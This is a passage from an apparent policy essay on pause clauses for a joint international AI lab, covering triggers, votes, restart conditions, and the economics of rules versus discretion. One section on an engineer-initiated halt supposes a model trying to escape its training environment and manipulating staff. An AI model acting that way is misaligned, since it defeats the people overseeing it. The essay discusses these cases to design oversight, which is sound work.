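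The veto could explain a lot of this, so it's hard to know how much to blame on discretion. Russia vetoed two resolutions in 2022 after invading Ukraine, and it could do that without disputing the meaning of aggression. *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* describes the Council as dramatically limited whenever a permanent member itself breaks the rules on force. An automatic rule would have removed the vote, but governments would still have had to send the troops or cut off trade.

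The UN eventually adopted a definition of aggression in 1974. It listed specific acts but let the Security Council decide that a listed act was not aggression, or that an unlisted one was. According to the lawyer Benjamin Ferencz's *Defining Aggression*, nobody involved disputed that the Council should have this discretion. Wilmshurst found that the definition has almost never guided the Council, which was its main purpose. That should worry anyone who hopes to settle the argument over a joint lab by publishing thresholds as advice to the voting members, who could ignore them too.

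The reasons from 1945 don't all apply equally well to a lab. The worry about incomplete lists does apply, and AI may well change faster than warfare did. But sanctions or military action against the wrong state could start or widen a war, whereas a mistaken pause would mainly delay the lab's work. A pause also requires much less of the members, who don't have to send anyone anywhere. The lab only has to stop what it is doing.

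### Voting under pressure

The main objection to letting members decide is time inconsistency. They would vote at the worst time, when they know which of them a pause would hurt. By then the lab would also have spent much of its budget, so the pressure to continue would probably be greater than at any time since they signed the treaty.

Advocates of discretion can answer that some of this pressure comes from facts the members ought to consider. If a rival is about to overtake the lab, members will find it harder to vote for a pause, but the rival's progress may also be a good reason not to pause. A rule that keeps this pressure out of the decision also excludes the information behind it. Economists have formal models of this trade-off between flexibility and commitment.

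Supporters of member votes can also argue that an automatic trigger only redirects political pressure. A government that would have voted to continue can pressure the certifier or threaten to leave the treaty. A vote at least makes that government take a position that its own public and the other members can see.

This is a good answer about rivals but a poor one about money already spent, which the lab can't recover by continuing. It is also less convincing when the member that gains most from continuing bears only part of the danger. Members could deal with some of this by requiring a large majority to go ahead, as MacAskill does for deployment, but he does the opposite for training. If the United States were the member under most pressure to continue, the other members could all vote to pause and still lose by 52 to 48.

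## Designs in which a trigger stops the work and a vote decides what follows

Drafters can combine a trigger with a vote. They can let the trigger stop the lab and have the members decide how long the stop lasts, or use the trigger only to require a vote. These designs differ mainly in what the lab does by default when neither side has enough votes.

### Five ways to combine a trigger with a vote

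Under a forced vote, a certified crossing requires the council to vote on a pause by a set date, say within thirty days. Work continues in the meantime. Members can no longer avoid the question by keeping it off the agenda. But the charter has to specify what happens if the council misses the date, because otherwise the council could ignore the deadline.

A lapsing pause stops the work immediately and ends after a fixed period unless the members extend it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, includes a similar rule. When "inaction poses a security risk", the head of its technical body can change the compute limits at once. The change expires after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and each has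 a veto, so either could end an emergency limit after thirty days by withholding approval.

An open-ended pause lasts until the members vote to restart. The EU's budget rules and the UN sanctions mechanism for Iran use a similar default, under which a penalty takes effect unless enough states vote to prevent it.

With checkpoints, work stops at fixed stages whatever the tests show, and continues only after somebody has approved a safety case. Nobody has to certify that a threshold has been crossed. The draft treaty has a simple checkpoint before training, where inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing to any run above 10²² FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes approve the intervals at which models are tested during development, and would let the institutes demand safety cases. The drawback is that a dangerous result between two stages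 doesn't stop the work.

A charter can also set two thresholds, a lower one at which the lab must report to its members and a higher one at which it must pause. The gap gives members time to read the evidence and consult their governments before a pause. Suppose the lab must report when a model completes half of its hacking tasks and pause when it completes three quarters. Members have five weeks if the score rises by 5 percentage points a week, but less than two if it rises by 15. The charter also needs a rule for ending the pause, which it must take from one of the other designs.

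### The same crossing under each design

The lab in the earlier example has ten members and needs seven votes to pass a decision. On day 0, a model in training completes 55 of 100 hacking tasks, above the threshold of one half. The evaluation board certifies on day 3 that the model crossed the threshold. The council votes on day 30, when six members want the lab stopped and four want it working.

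The lapsing pause lasts thirty days from certification. The next checkpoint comes on day 20, when the training run ends. In the design with two thresholds, the reporting threshold is one half and the pause threshold is three quarters.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 40 | Result of the vote on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced vote | Working | Working | Working | Six votes for a pause, one too few |
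| Lapsing pause | Working | Stopped | Working | Six votes to extend, one too few, so the pause ends on day 33 |
| Open-ended pause | Working | Stopped | Stopped | Four votes to restart, three too few |
| Checkpoints | Working | Working | Stopped | Four votes to approve the safety case, three too few |
| Two thresholds | Working | Working | Working | The crossing requires only a report; six votes for a pause, one too few |

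By day 40, the default matters only because neither side has seven votes. If seven members wanted the lab stopped, it would be stopped under all five designs. If seven wanted it working, it would be working under all five, provided its staff had written a safety case for the checkpoint. The design still affects how much work the lab does before the vote, which could be four weeks or none.

None of the designs stops the lab on day 1, because nobody has certified the result yet. Training therefore continues for at least three more days.

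### Letting any engineer stop the run

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes closing this gap by giving the people who work on a training run the power to stop it. The proposal is for a project controlled by the US government alone, and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

Suppose an engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. The protocol would work roughly like this:

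1. The engineer asks a designated colleague to halt the run, and nobody else has to agree. Senior staff take turns in this role. Whoever holds it stays away from the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within an hour, the engineer justifies the halt in a report to two internal teams, one that checks compliance with safety rules and one that estimates risk.
3. If the threat seems credible, the Board and a senior official in the executive branch hear of it within several more hours.
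4. If nobody has resolved the problem by then, the Board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

Longer pauses need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line.

An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause, but thinks letting them pause work immediately is more cautious, since nobody can rule out an AI improving itself drastically within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond an hour limits the damage from a false alarm. An hour's pause would delay a week-long training run by about 0.6%.

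As the pause goes on, the need for support shifts from those who want to stop the run to those who want to resume it. At first, the engineer needs someone senior to agree, or the run resumes. Once the Board takes over, those who want to resume need the support, because Hastings-Woodhouse says restarting after a pause should require a supermajority. If the Board had five members and needed four votes, two members could keep the run stopped.

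At each checkpoint, the technical team has to present a safety case and win approval from a supermajority of the Board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before pre-training (the main training run), before post-training (further training that refines the model), before internal use, and whenever staff want to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. The Board could allow internal use for some purposes and refuse it for others.

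These checkpoints could hold the project up for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the project continue only with a safety case, but doubts that anyone can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. The paper therefore concludes that "pauses are likely to be necessary".

The protocol also has two thresholds, one for reporting and one for pausing, and the capabilities that require a report should be well short of those that require a pause. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time the computing effort behind a model grew by a set factor (after allowing for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time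 such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### When the board represents states

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian Board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress. One model is the safety board for American nuclear weapons facilities, whose members the President appoints and the Senate confirms. As far as possible, the Board would judge only whether the work was technically safe and leave diplomacy and strategy to others.

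Delegates from member states would struggle to keep those questions apart. In Forethought's plan for a joint lab, every country with more than 1% of the investment has a representative on the board of governors. A delegate might reject a sound safety case because companies at home need time to catch up, or accept a weak one because their government is waiting for the model. A charter could have an expert panel judge the safety case and leave the rest to the states, but the states would then give up much of the control that a vote was supposed to preserve.

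A supermajority rule on a board of experts mainly guards against approving something dangerous by mistake, but on a board of states it also gives a minority bargaining power. A government could trade its vote on a restart for a data centre or a larger share of the lab's income. Even so, a two-thirds rule at checkpoints would let the other members of MacAskill's lab block training, just as they can block deployment.

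Hastings-Woodhouse's design also lets the President order an immediate halt to any training run, for example during a diplomatic crisis, and it's unclear who would have this power in a joint lab. If every head of government had it, the lab could work only while none of them objected. A charter might instead let each government stop the work for a day or two, and require a vote for anything longer.

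The risk of sabotage is probably greater too. Some of the lab's engineers may come from countries with rival programmes, or from countries that have just lost a vote on pausing. That makes the one-hour limit more important. But ten delegations can't get instructions from their capitals in a few hours, so someone must be able to hold the stop until they vote. In the invented example, the engineer could stop the run on day 0, and the lab's director could extend the stop until certification on day 3. A lapsing or open-ended pause could then take over, so the lab would be stopped on both day 1 and day 10.

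### How a pause ends

The members also need a restart condition to vote on, which sets out what someone must show or decide before paused work resumes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines such conditions for a treaty between NATO countries and China that caps the compute used in training. Finke distinguishes relaxation, which raises the cap, from termination, which ends the agreement for good. In a joint lab, relaxation would correspond to letting a paused model continue, and termination to deleting the pause clause from the charter.

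Older treaties offer little help with this. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke grades possible conditions on four qualities, ranked in this order: accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen), sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves to states), verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that someone has met it) and precedent (how well similar conditions have worked before). The table shows the grades for the conditions a lab could most easily borrow.

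| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Society and safety research are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties will specify a condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

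A fixed time is the easiest condition to apply, but the danger may be just as great when the time is up. Developers can also use the wait to prepare for faster work afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might generate training data in advance during a pause, and that an international slowdown could leave a lot of computing power unused. AI could advance very quickly once the agreement ended. A lab that paused for ninety days while its members kept buying chips would have a small version of the same problem.

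In November, Anthropic decided to delay its next pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay will last "at least six weeks", mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. A company can judge for itself whether six weeks have been enough, but ten governments would probably need a test to decide.

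An incident-free period is a poor test for ending a pause, because someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident. Finke adds that a good record under the restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

Better preparation is the most accurate condition in the table, but it's hard to measure. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours of testing, nobody had succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If the charter had required only the first test, the lab could have restarted with a system that outsiders would defeat within days.

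Finke therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and working out the conditions later. During the agreement's initial five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. If they couldn't agree on that either, the agreement would presumably lapse at the end of its term.

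Five years would be a very long pause for a lab, but the same approach could work over a few months. Finke expects a global AI project to need its own conditions for starting and ending restrictions, though it could set them under much better circumstances than competing developers could. The drawback of waiting is that members would write the restart test already knowing whom the pause was hurting. A charter could reduce this problem by including a provisional test that would apply unless seven members agreed on a better one.

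Restarting can also be gradual. For American companies, the AI Futures Project suggests a pause in which all computing power goes to serving outside customers. Later, perhaps 70% would go to customers, 25% to safety research with published results, and 5% to improving AI. A joint lab could move between such levels, with auditors checking how it used its chips.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Work could therefore restart even if the models were no safer than before.

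A member can also escape a pause by leaving the treaty. Finke would require four months' notice, since that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a data centre for training the most advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. With a short notice period, a member that expected a long pause might leave and continue the work at home.

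### Who benefits from a deadlock

Defenders of rules complain that a restart vote brings back the politics that the trigger was meant to keep out. The trigger stops the lab, but a few weeks later the members vote under the same pressures that would have kept them from pausing. The problem is worst when a pause lapses unless it is extended, because members who want to resume work only have to block the extension. In the invented example, four governments could block an extension that the other six wanted.

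Defenders of votes worry, by contrast, that a pause may never end if ending it requires a majority. A member with its own national programme could keep the joint lab closed while that programme caught up. The danger grows with the size of the majority required and is greatest when every member has a veto. The draft treaty's technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe, but the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. If that veto covers decisions about individual training runs, either country could cancel a pause or prevent a restart.

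Each complaint is right about the design it fits best. As with triggers in general, the choice should depend on how large the danger is and how good the test is, with open-ended pauses kept for possible catastrophes. One charter could use both designs, with a lower threshold that triggers a lapsing pause and a higher one that triggers an open-ended pause.

A drafter could also lower the majority needed for a restart over time. A restart might need eight of the ten votes in the first three months, seven in the next three and six after that. A small minority could then delay the restart but not prevent it forever. Members who wanted to continue could still wait for the majority to drop, so defenders of rules would probably want the lower majorities to apply only once independent experts had accepted a safety case.

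That would make a permanent stop possible again if nobody could write an acceptable safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this possibility and thinks a project should prepare for it. States that had paid for a joint lab might find it much harder to accept, especially if their rivals were still working.

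## Would members keep a promise to pause? The theory of rules and discretion

A pause clause works only if the members follow it, and by the time a model crosses the threshold they may have good reasons not to. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly for central banks, which want people to believe they will keep inflation low.

In the earlier example of time inconsistency, four of the lab's ten members had more to lose from a pause than the other six. More surprisingly, the economists showed that a group can break its own best plan even when all its members want the same thing.

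### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a government that would prefer nobody to live on a certain flood plain. It could announce that it won't build dams there, but people know that once houses are standing, the government will think dams worth their cost. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but fewer people would invent things if they expected copying to be allowed.

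Kydland and Prescott call a plan consistent if each step is the best one available when its time comes, given what people have already done and that the government will choose later steps the same way. The best plan often fails this test. People base what they do today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, so a promise about tomorrow can be valuable today. When tomorrow comes, people have already made those decisions, and the government no longer has a reason to keep the promise in order to influence them.

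Policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. A lab whose members had identical interests could therefore have it too.

### Why a government can't keep surprising people

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the argument into a short calculation. A government tries to minimise the loss

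L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the government gains from each point of unexpected inflation. It gains because people have already agreed wages and lent money on the basis of the rate they expected. By Barro and Gordon's estimate, one extra point of surprise inflation in 1981 would have cut the real value of the American public debt by about $10 billion.

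People form their expectations first, so the government takes πᵉ as given. A small rise in π adds aπ per unit to the loss through higher inflation and subtracts b per unit through the surprise, so the government raises inflation until aπ = b, or π = b/a. People can work this out too, so they expect b/a. There is then no surprise and no gain in output, and the government's loss is b²/(2a). If a binding rule sets inflation at zero, people expect zero and the loss is zero.

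The table uses a = 1 and b = 2, with inflation in per cent.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government obeys a binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government decides freely | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The government breaks a rule that people believed | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The government likes the outcome in the last row best, so people don't believe a promise of zero inflation unless something holds the government to it.

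### The same problem with a pause

Suppose a joint lab promises to pause if one of its models crosses a threshold. In return, rival companies and states outside the lab hold back, perhaps by postponing a large data centre. By pausing, the members would lose 6 units of value and avoid a risk worth 3. The outsiders' restraint is worth 5 to the members.

Before anyone has acted, the promise is worth making, since the members would gain 8 units and give up 6. But by the time a model crosses the threshold, the outsiders would already have held back. Pausing would then gain the members only 3 units, and they would still give up 6, so they would vote to continue. The outsiders expect this, so they never hold back. The members end up with nothing, when a promise they were certain to keep would have left them 2 units better off.

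The result depends on the 5 units. If outsiders would behave the same way whatever the lab promised, a pause would do more harm than good, and the members would be right to refuse it. Advocates of a trigger who rely on this argument need to say who would hold back because of the promise. The promise could also influence a government that would join the lab, or give it chips, only if the charter contained a pause clause.

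Members are tempted to break a worthwhile promise only when the risk is between 1 and 6 units. Below 1, the promise isn't worth making, and above 6, they will pause without having promised anything.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that companies pause voluntarily in a model of AI competition. The leading company races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It can do this partly because the rival also wants to avoid disaster. This weakens the case for a binding rule against the worst dangers, where earlier examples suggested a rule would be most useful. A rule would still help if members underestimated the danger, or if most of the harm would fall on other people. For example, avoiding a risk might be worth 12 units to the whole world but only 3 to the lab's members.

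Negotiators could also reduce the temptation to break the promise by changing when the outsiders hold back. The members will pause if more than 3 of the 5 units are still to come when a model crosses the threshold and the outsiders would withhold them after a broken promise. This works for a postponed data centre, which a rival can still build, but not for a technical secret that the outsiders have already handed over.

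### A board more cautious than its members

One remedy is to give the decision to someone who dislikes the danger more than the members do. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives "too large" a weight to stable inflation. In Barro and Gordon's example, a banker who thinks inflation is twice as harmful as the public does will choose 1% inflation instead of 2%, which reduces the public's loss from 2 to 0.5.

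Even so, Rogoff found that the ideal banker's extra weight on inflation is finite. A central bank also has to respond to shocks such as a sudden oil shortage, and a banker who cares too much about inflation will let employment swing too widely after a large one.

Suppose a lab's members hand the pause decision to a board that weighs every danger two and a half times as heavily as they do. The board counts the 3 units of risk as 7.5, which is more than the 6 lost by pausing, so it pauses, and outsiders who know the board's views expect it to. But the board is too cautious in other cases. If a pause would lose the members 15 units and spare them a risk worth 8, pausing would be a mistake even after adding 5 for the outsiders' restraint. The board would count the risk as 20 and pause anyway.

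The members could dismiss or ignore a board like this, so appointing one helps only if getting rid of it is harder than voting against a pause.

### Putting a price on an override

Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the government should keep the power to overrule a cautious central banker but face a penalty for using it. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, describes this as a middle ground between theories in which the penalty for overriding an institution is prohibitive and theories in which there is no penalty.

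In the lab example, an ordinary pause leaves the members 3 units worse off once the outsiders have held back, so they will pause if the penalty for overriding is more than 3. Now suppose that in an emergency, such as a hostile state being about to overtake the lab, a pause would set the members back 15 units instead of 6. Their net loss from pausing would be 12, so they will override if the penalty is less than 12. Any penalty between 3 and 12 therefore keeps the ordinary pause and lets the members continue in the emergency.

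A price of 5 is a natural choice within this range because it equals the value of the outsiders' restraint. The members would then override a pause only when its cost exceeded 8, its total benefit to them.

The next table shows the members' average gain, assuming that one crossing in ten is an emergency, that outsiders hold back in proportion to how often they expect the lab to pause, and that the penalty for an override is a real loss to members.

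| Charter | Ordinary crossing | Emergency | Value of outsiders' restraint | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote freely | Work continues | Work continues | 0 | 0 |
| Pause with no override | Pause | Pause | 5 | 1.1 |
| Pause with an override costing 5 | Pause | Override | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Pause with an override costing 11 | Pause | Override | 4.5 | 0.7 |

An override with a moderate penalty works better than either a free vote or an absolute rule. If the penalty is too high, members would be better off with no override at all, because they incur such a large penalty in each emergency.

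In Lohmann's model the government never overrides the central banker, because the banker knows when it is about to step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. A lab's board could do the same by shortening the pause. Suppose a ninety-day pause would leave the members 12 units worse off in an emergency, and the loss builds up evenly. A pause of about 37 days would leave them just under 5 units worse off, which is too little to give them a reason to override it. The board could not make this adjustment if the charter fixed the length of every pause.

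### How much freedom to leave

A related question is how much discretion members should have without penalty. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied this for a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public doesn't. A tight rule prevents the bank from using this knowledge, but a loose one lets it claim every month that conditions justify more inflation.

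In their simplest example the bank tries to maximise

R = −½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

where μ is inflation and x is what people expected it to be. U is the natural rate of unemployment, which gives the bank its reason to surprise people, so a higher U means more temptation. θ is the bank's private information about how much inflation is appropriate. It is zero on average and has variance σ².

If the bank could commit itself, it would choose μ = θ/2. If it is free to choose each month, it chooses μ = U + θ/2. It still responds correctly to its information, but the extra inflation U does no good because everyone expects it. This adds U²/2 to the average loss. A rule that holds inflation at zero avoids that loss but ignores the information, which adds σ²/4 instead. Complete freedom is therefore better than the fixed rule only when σ² is more than twice U².

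The best arrangement in the model is usually a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate up to it. The cap should fall as the temptation grows and rise as the private information becomes more important. If the temptation is severe and the information matters little, "the optimal degree of discretion is none."

A joint lab could copy this with two levels of capability. Between the lower and upper levels, the members would vote on whether to pause. Above the upper level, the lab would have to pause. Founders would set the upper level low if they expected members to be under great pressure to continue, and higher if they thought members would know important things that no rule could take into account.

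The argument for discretion holds only if members have private information, meaning something they know but can't prove to outsiders, such as a secret service's report on a rival's data centre. A test score isn't private if outsiders can see it, because the charter can then name the score that starts a pause. Even the position of rivals, which earlier looked like a strong reason for a vote, could go into a rule if a certifier could measure it.

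Athey and colleagues do not count responses to rare events as discretion, and they say everyone agrees that rules need escape clauses for such events. So a charter could include one for emergencies even if it gave members no discretion in ordinary cases.

### A threshold that a model might cross only once

Central banks get to keep their promises repeatedly, an advantage a lab would lack. Governments publish inflation figures every month. If a central bank lets inflation rise this year, people will trust it less next year, and fear of losing that trust may be enough to make the bank keep inflation low.

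Barro and Gordon worked out how far reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, a government that breaks its promise faces one period of distrust. With a = 1 and b = 2, breaking a promise of zero inflation brings a gain of 2 now and a loss of 2 in the next period. The government cares somewhat less about the next period, so the threat isn't quite enough. If it counts a loss in the next period at a fraction q of one today, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

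π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

which is about 0.1% when q is 0.9 and 0.67% when q is 0.5. Reputation works nearly as well as a rule for a patient government, but much less well for one that expects to lose power soon. If everyone knows when the last period will be, it doesn't work at all. The government has no reason to keep its promise in that period, so people won't trust it in the one before, and so on back to the start.

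The members of a lab would need to expect a lot of crossings. Each time they keep their promise to pause, they give up 3 units, and in return they keep the outsiders' trust, which is worth 2 units at each later crossing. Suppose outsiders never forgive a broken promise, and after each crossing there is a chance δ of another. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

so δ has to be at least 60%. If outsiders forgave the lab after one round, as in Barro and Gordon's model, even a certain second crossing wouldn't be enough.

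There may not be time for many crossings. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that, at full speed, AI would take a year and a half to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Members might also think the next model will give them such a lead that they no longer need anyone's trust. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise this problem for American promises not to use powerful AI against other countries. States usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that was far enough ahead might not care.

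Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the lab has broken its promise. If it keeps working, that may be because no model has crossed the threshold or because the members have persuaded the certifier to ignore one that has. In a version of Barro and Gordon's model where inflation depends partly on luck, people have to withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some level, so they sometimes punish a government that did nothing wrong. A lab could likewise lose its reputation after an ambiguous test, even if it kept its promise. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple so that everyone could see when a policymaker had broken one, and this seems even more important for a lab that may be tested only once.

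### Promises that get harder to keep

A pause also becomes harder to enforce as it goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that both stop advancing AI but could restart in secret. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but only 1 if the other finds out in time and restarts its own work. The threat to restart is believable because a country that waits while the other advances gets only 0.6, less than it would get by racing.

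If u is the chance that cheating goes undetected for long enough, a country that cheats gets 1 + 2.2u on average. It will therefore keep the agreement if u is below about 68%, which means inspectors need to catch only about a third of attempts in time.

But inspectors have less and less time to find a secret programme, because the countries keep adding computing power during the pause and the programme could catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly. The country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Inspections would therefore have to become more intensive, and after about 19 months they would cost more than the agreement was worth. If they cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months. If they cost twice as much, it couldn't start.

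The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. But the underlying problem applies to any pause during which chips keep accumulating. For a joint lab, the danger would come from members' secret programmes at home. A ninety-day pause would hardly change the time available. An open-ended pause might need inspections that become stricter every few months, or a limit on new chips.

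### Who could make a government pay

Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect, which would make discretion "all but impossible". A charter could use a shorter delay, as long as it outlasted the training run that members wanted to save. But the members could vote to ignore the delay. A national parliament can bind its central bank by law, but no court can compel a government to obey a treaty. The enforcement provisions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which the other members would have to be willing to use.

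This is a problem for the costly override as well, because somebody has to penalize the members for using it. Lohmann argues that institutions get their strength from an audience that will punish anyone who breaks their rules. A man who talks about marriage over dinner can later say he was misunderstood, but that is much harder after a wedding in front of both families. Voters can punish a government severely, but they rarely follow the details well enough to excuse a justified exception. Experts can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but they have less power to punish.

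Lohmann thinks international organisations are short of both kinds of audience. The International Monetary Fund often lends to countries on condition that they reform their economies, and many don't comply. Voters in the countries that run the Fund don't know or care enough to object. A joint AI lab would probably attract more attention than the Fund, at least if people thought its models could kill them. It is much less certain that voters would punish their own government for continuing when a rival country might benefit from a pause.

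A deposit could give members a reason to pause even if nobody at home was paying attention. Patell and Guest discuss having a state put assets in escrow, which it gets back only if it keeps its promise. A lab's members could deposit something worth 5 units with a neutral party and lose it if they overrode a pause. But if AI made the world much richer, a deposit that looked large when they signed the charter could look trivial by the time of the vote. The members could instead deposit computing power or shares in the lab, which would probably gain value as AI improved.

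A new government might also care less about the promise than the government that signed it. Patell and Guest point out that many theories of credible promises assume a state's aims stay fixed, although elections and changes of staff can alter them quickly. A deposit helps here too, because the new government would also lose it by breaking the promise.

Some proposals would build the limits into the chips, so that a forbidden training run wouldn't work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies a case in which this could be less stable than inspections. If one country secretly learns how to disable the limits, the others may need a long time to disable the limits on their own chips after they find out, and the cheating country's lead grows in the meantime. Limits in the chips look better than inspections if even a brief violation could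 be catastrophic, because the others would then have no time to respond to what inspectors found.

### Telling temptation from information

The basic problem carries over from central banks to a lab, provided that outsiders would hold back in return for a promise and couldn't reverse that choice later. The case for attaching a penalty to overrides also carries over, if someone can impose the penalty. Athey and colleagues' conclusion about how much freedom to allow holds too, though someone has to enforce the upper limit. Reputation carries over least well, and a lab shouldn't count on it to replace a binding rule.

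The choice between a trigger and a vote depends largely on whether members' temptation to break their promise to pause matters more than their private information. Members will always say the information matters more, so the founders would need ways to check that claim.

If members use their discretion only to keep working above a threshold, and never to stop below it, they are probably giving in to temptation rather than acting on secret information. Such information should sometimes show that a model is more dangerous than its test score suggests, and sometimes that it is less dangerous.

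A lab could also show the members' secret briefing to a panel of people with security clearance but no stake in the work, and ask them to vote separately. If the panel usually agreed with the members, the information would explain the members' decisions, but if it usually voted to pause when they voted to continue, temptation would be the better explanation. The lab could also compare the members' votes with each other. Delegates who have read the same briefing should tend to shift their views in the same direction, so a split between those with a lot to lose from a pause and those with little would be suspicious.

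Members could write down in advance what evidence would make them pause, and the lab could later check whether they had changed their minds without learning anything new. The lab could also require them to explain each exception. Kehoe, one of the three economists behind the inflation cap, suggests in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that the American central bank should have to give Congress detailed reasons whenever it misses a target by more than a set amount. A lab might have to keep its reasons secret at first, but it could publish them after a year or two, when outsiders could check whether the rival's data centre had existed.

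The founders would not have this evidence when they signed the charter. They could start by giving members little freedom and allow more if the record showed that members had used it well. Starting with more freedom and tightening the rule later would be risky, since members who had given in to temptation would be voting on the change.

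## How have binding rules fared at central banks?

Central banks have tried much of what economists' models of rules and discretion recommend, from loose promises about interest rates to an exchange rate fixed by law. These commitments concerned matters less dangerous than advanced AI, but a long public record shows which ones lasted.

### Two promises about unemployment

After the 2008 financial crisis, the American and British central banks cut interest rates almost to zero. They wanted people to believe that rates would stay low, so each tied a promise about future rates to the unemployment rate. In December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its main rate at 0–0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%. The promise applied only while the Fed forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and the public's long-term expectations of inflation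 stayed steady.

The Bank of England followed eight months later with a threshold of 7%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) sets out three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise:

- The bank's rate-setting committee thinks inflation is more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation drift too far from the 2% target.
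- A separate committee, responsible for financial stability, finds that low rates pose a serious threat which regulators can't contain by other means.

The rate-setters judged whether the first two conditions were met, so they could release themselves from the promise. The third condition required a finding from another committee, though the bank's governor sat on both committees.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
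|---|---|---|
| Unemployment when the promise began | 7.7% | About 8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | Probably during 2015 | As likely before the third quarter of 2016 as after |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| When the bank announced new guidance | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rise in interest rates | December 2015 | November 2017 |

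Unemployment fell much faster than either bank had forecast. When it made its promise, the Federal Reserve (2012) projected a rate between 6.8% and 7.3% at the end of 2014, but the rate was already 6.3% in April of that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014). In Britain, almost half a million more people found work in about six months, while output per worker hardly improved. In its February *Inflation Report* (2014), the Bank of England therefore replaced the 7% threshold with the broader aim of using up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years.

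### Thresholds and triggers

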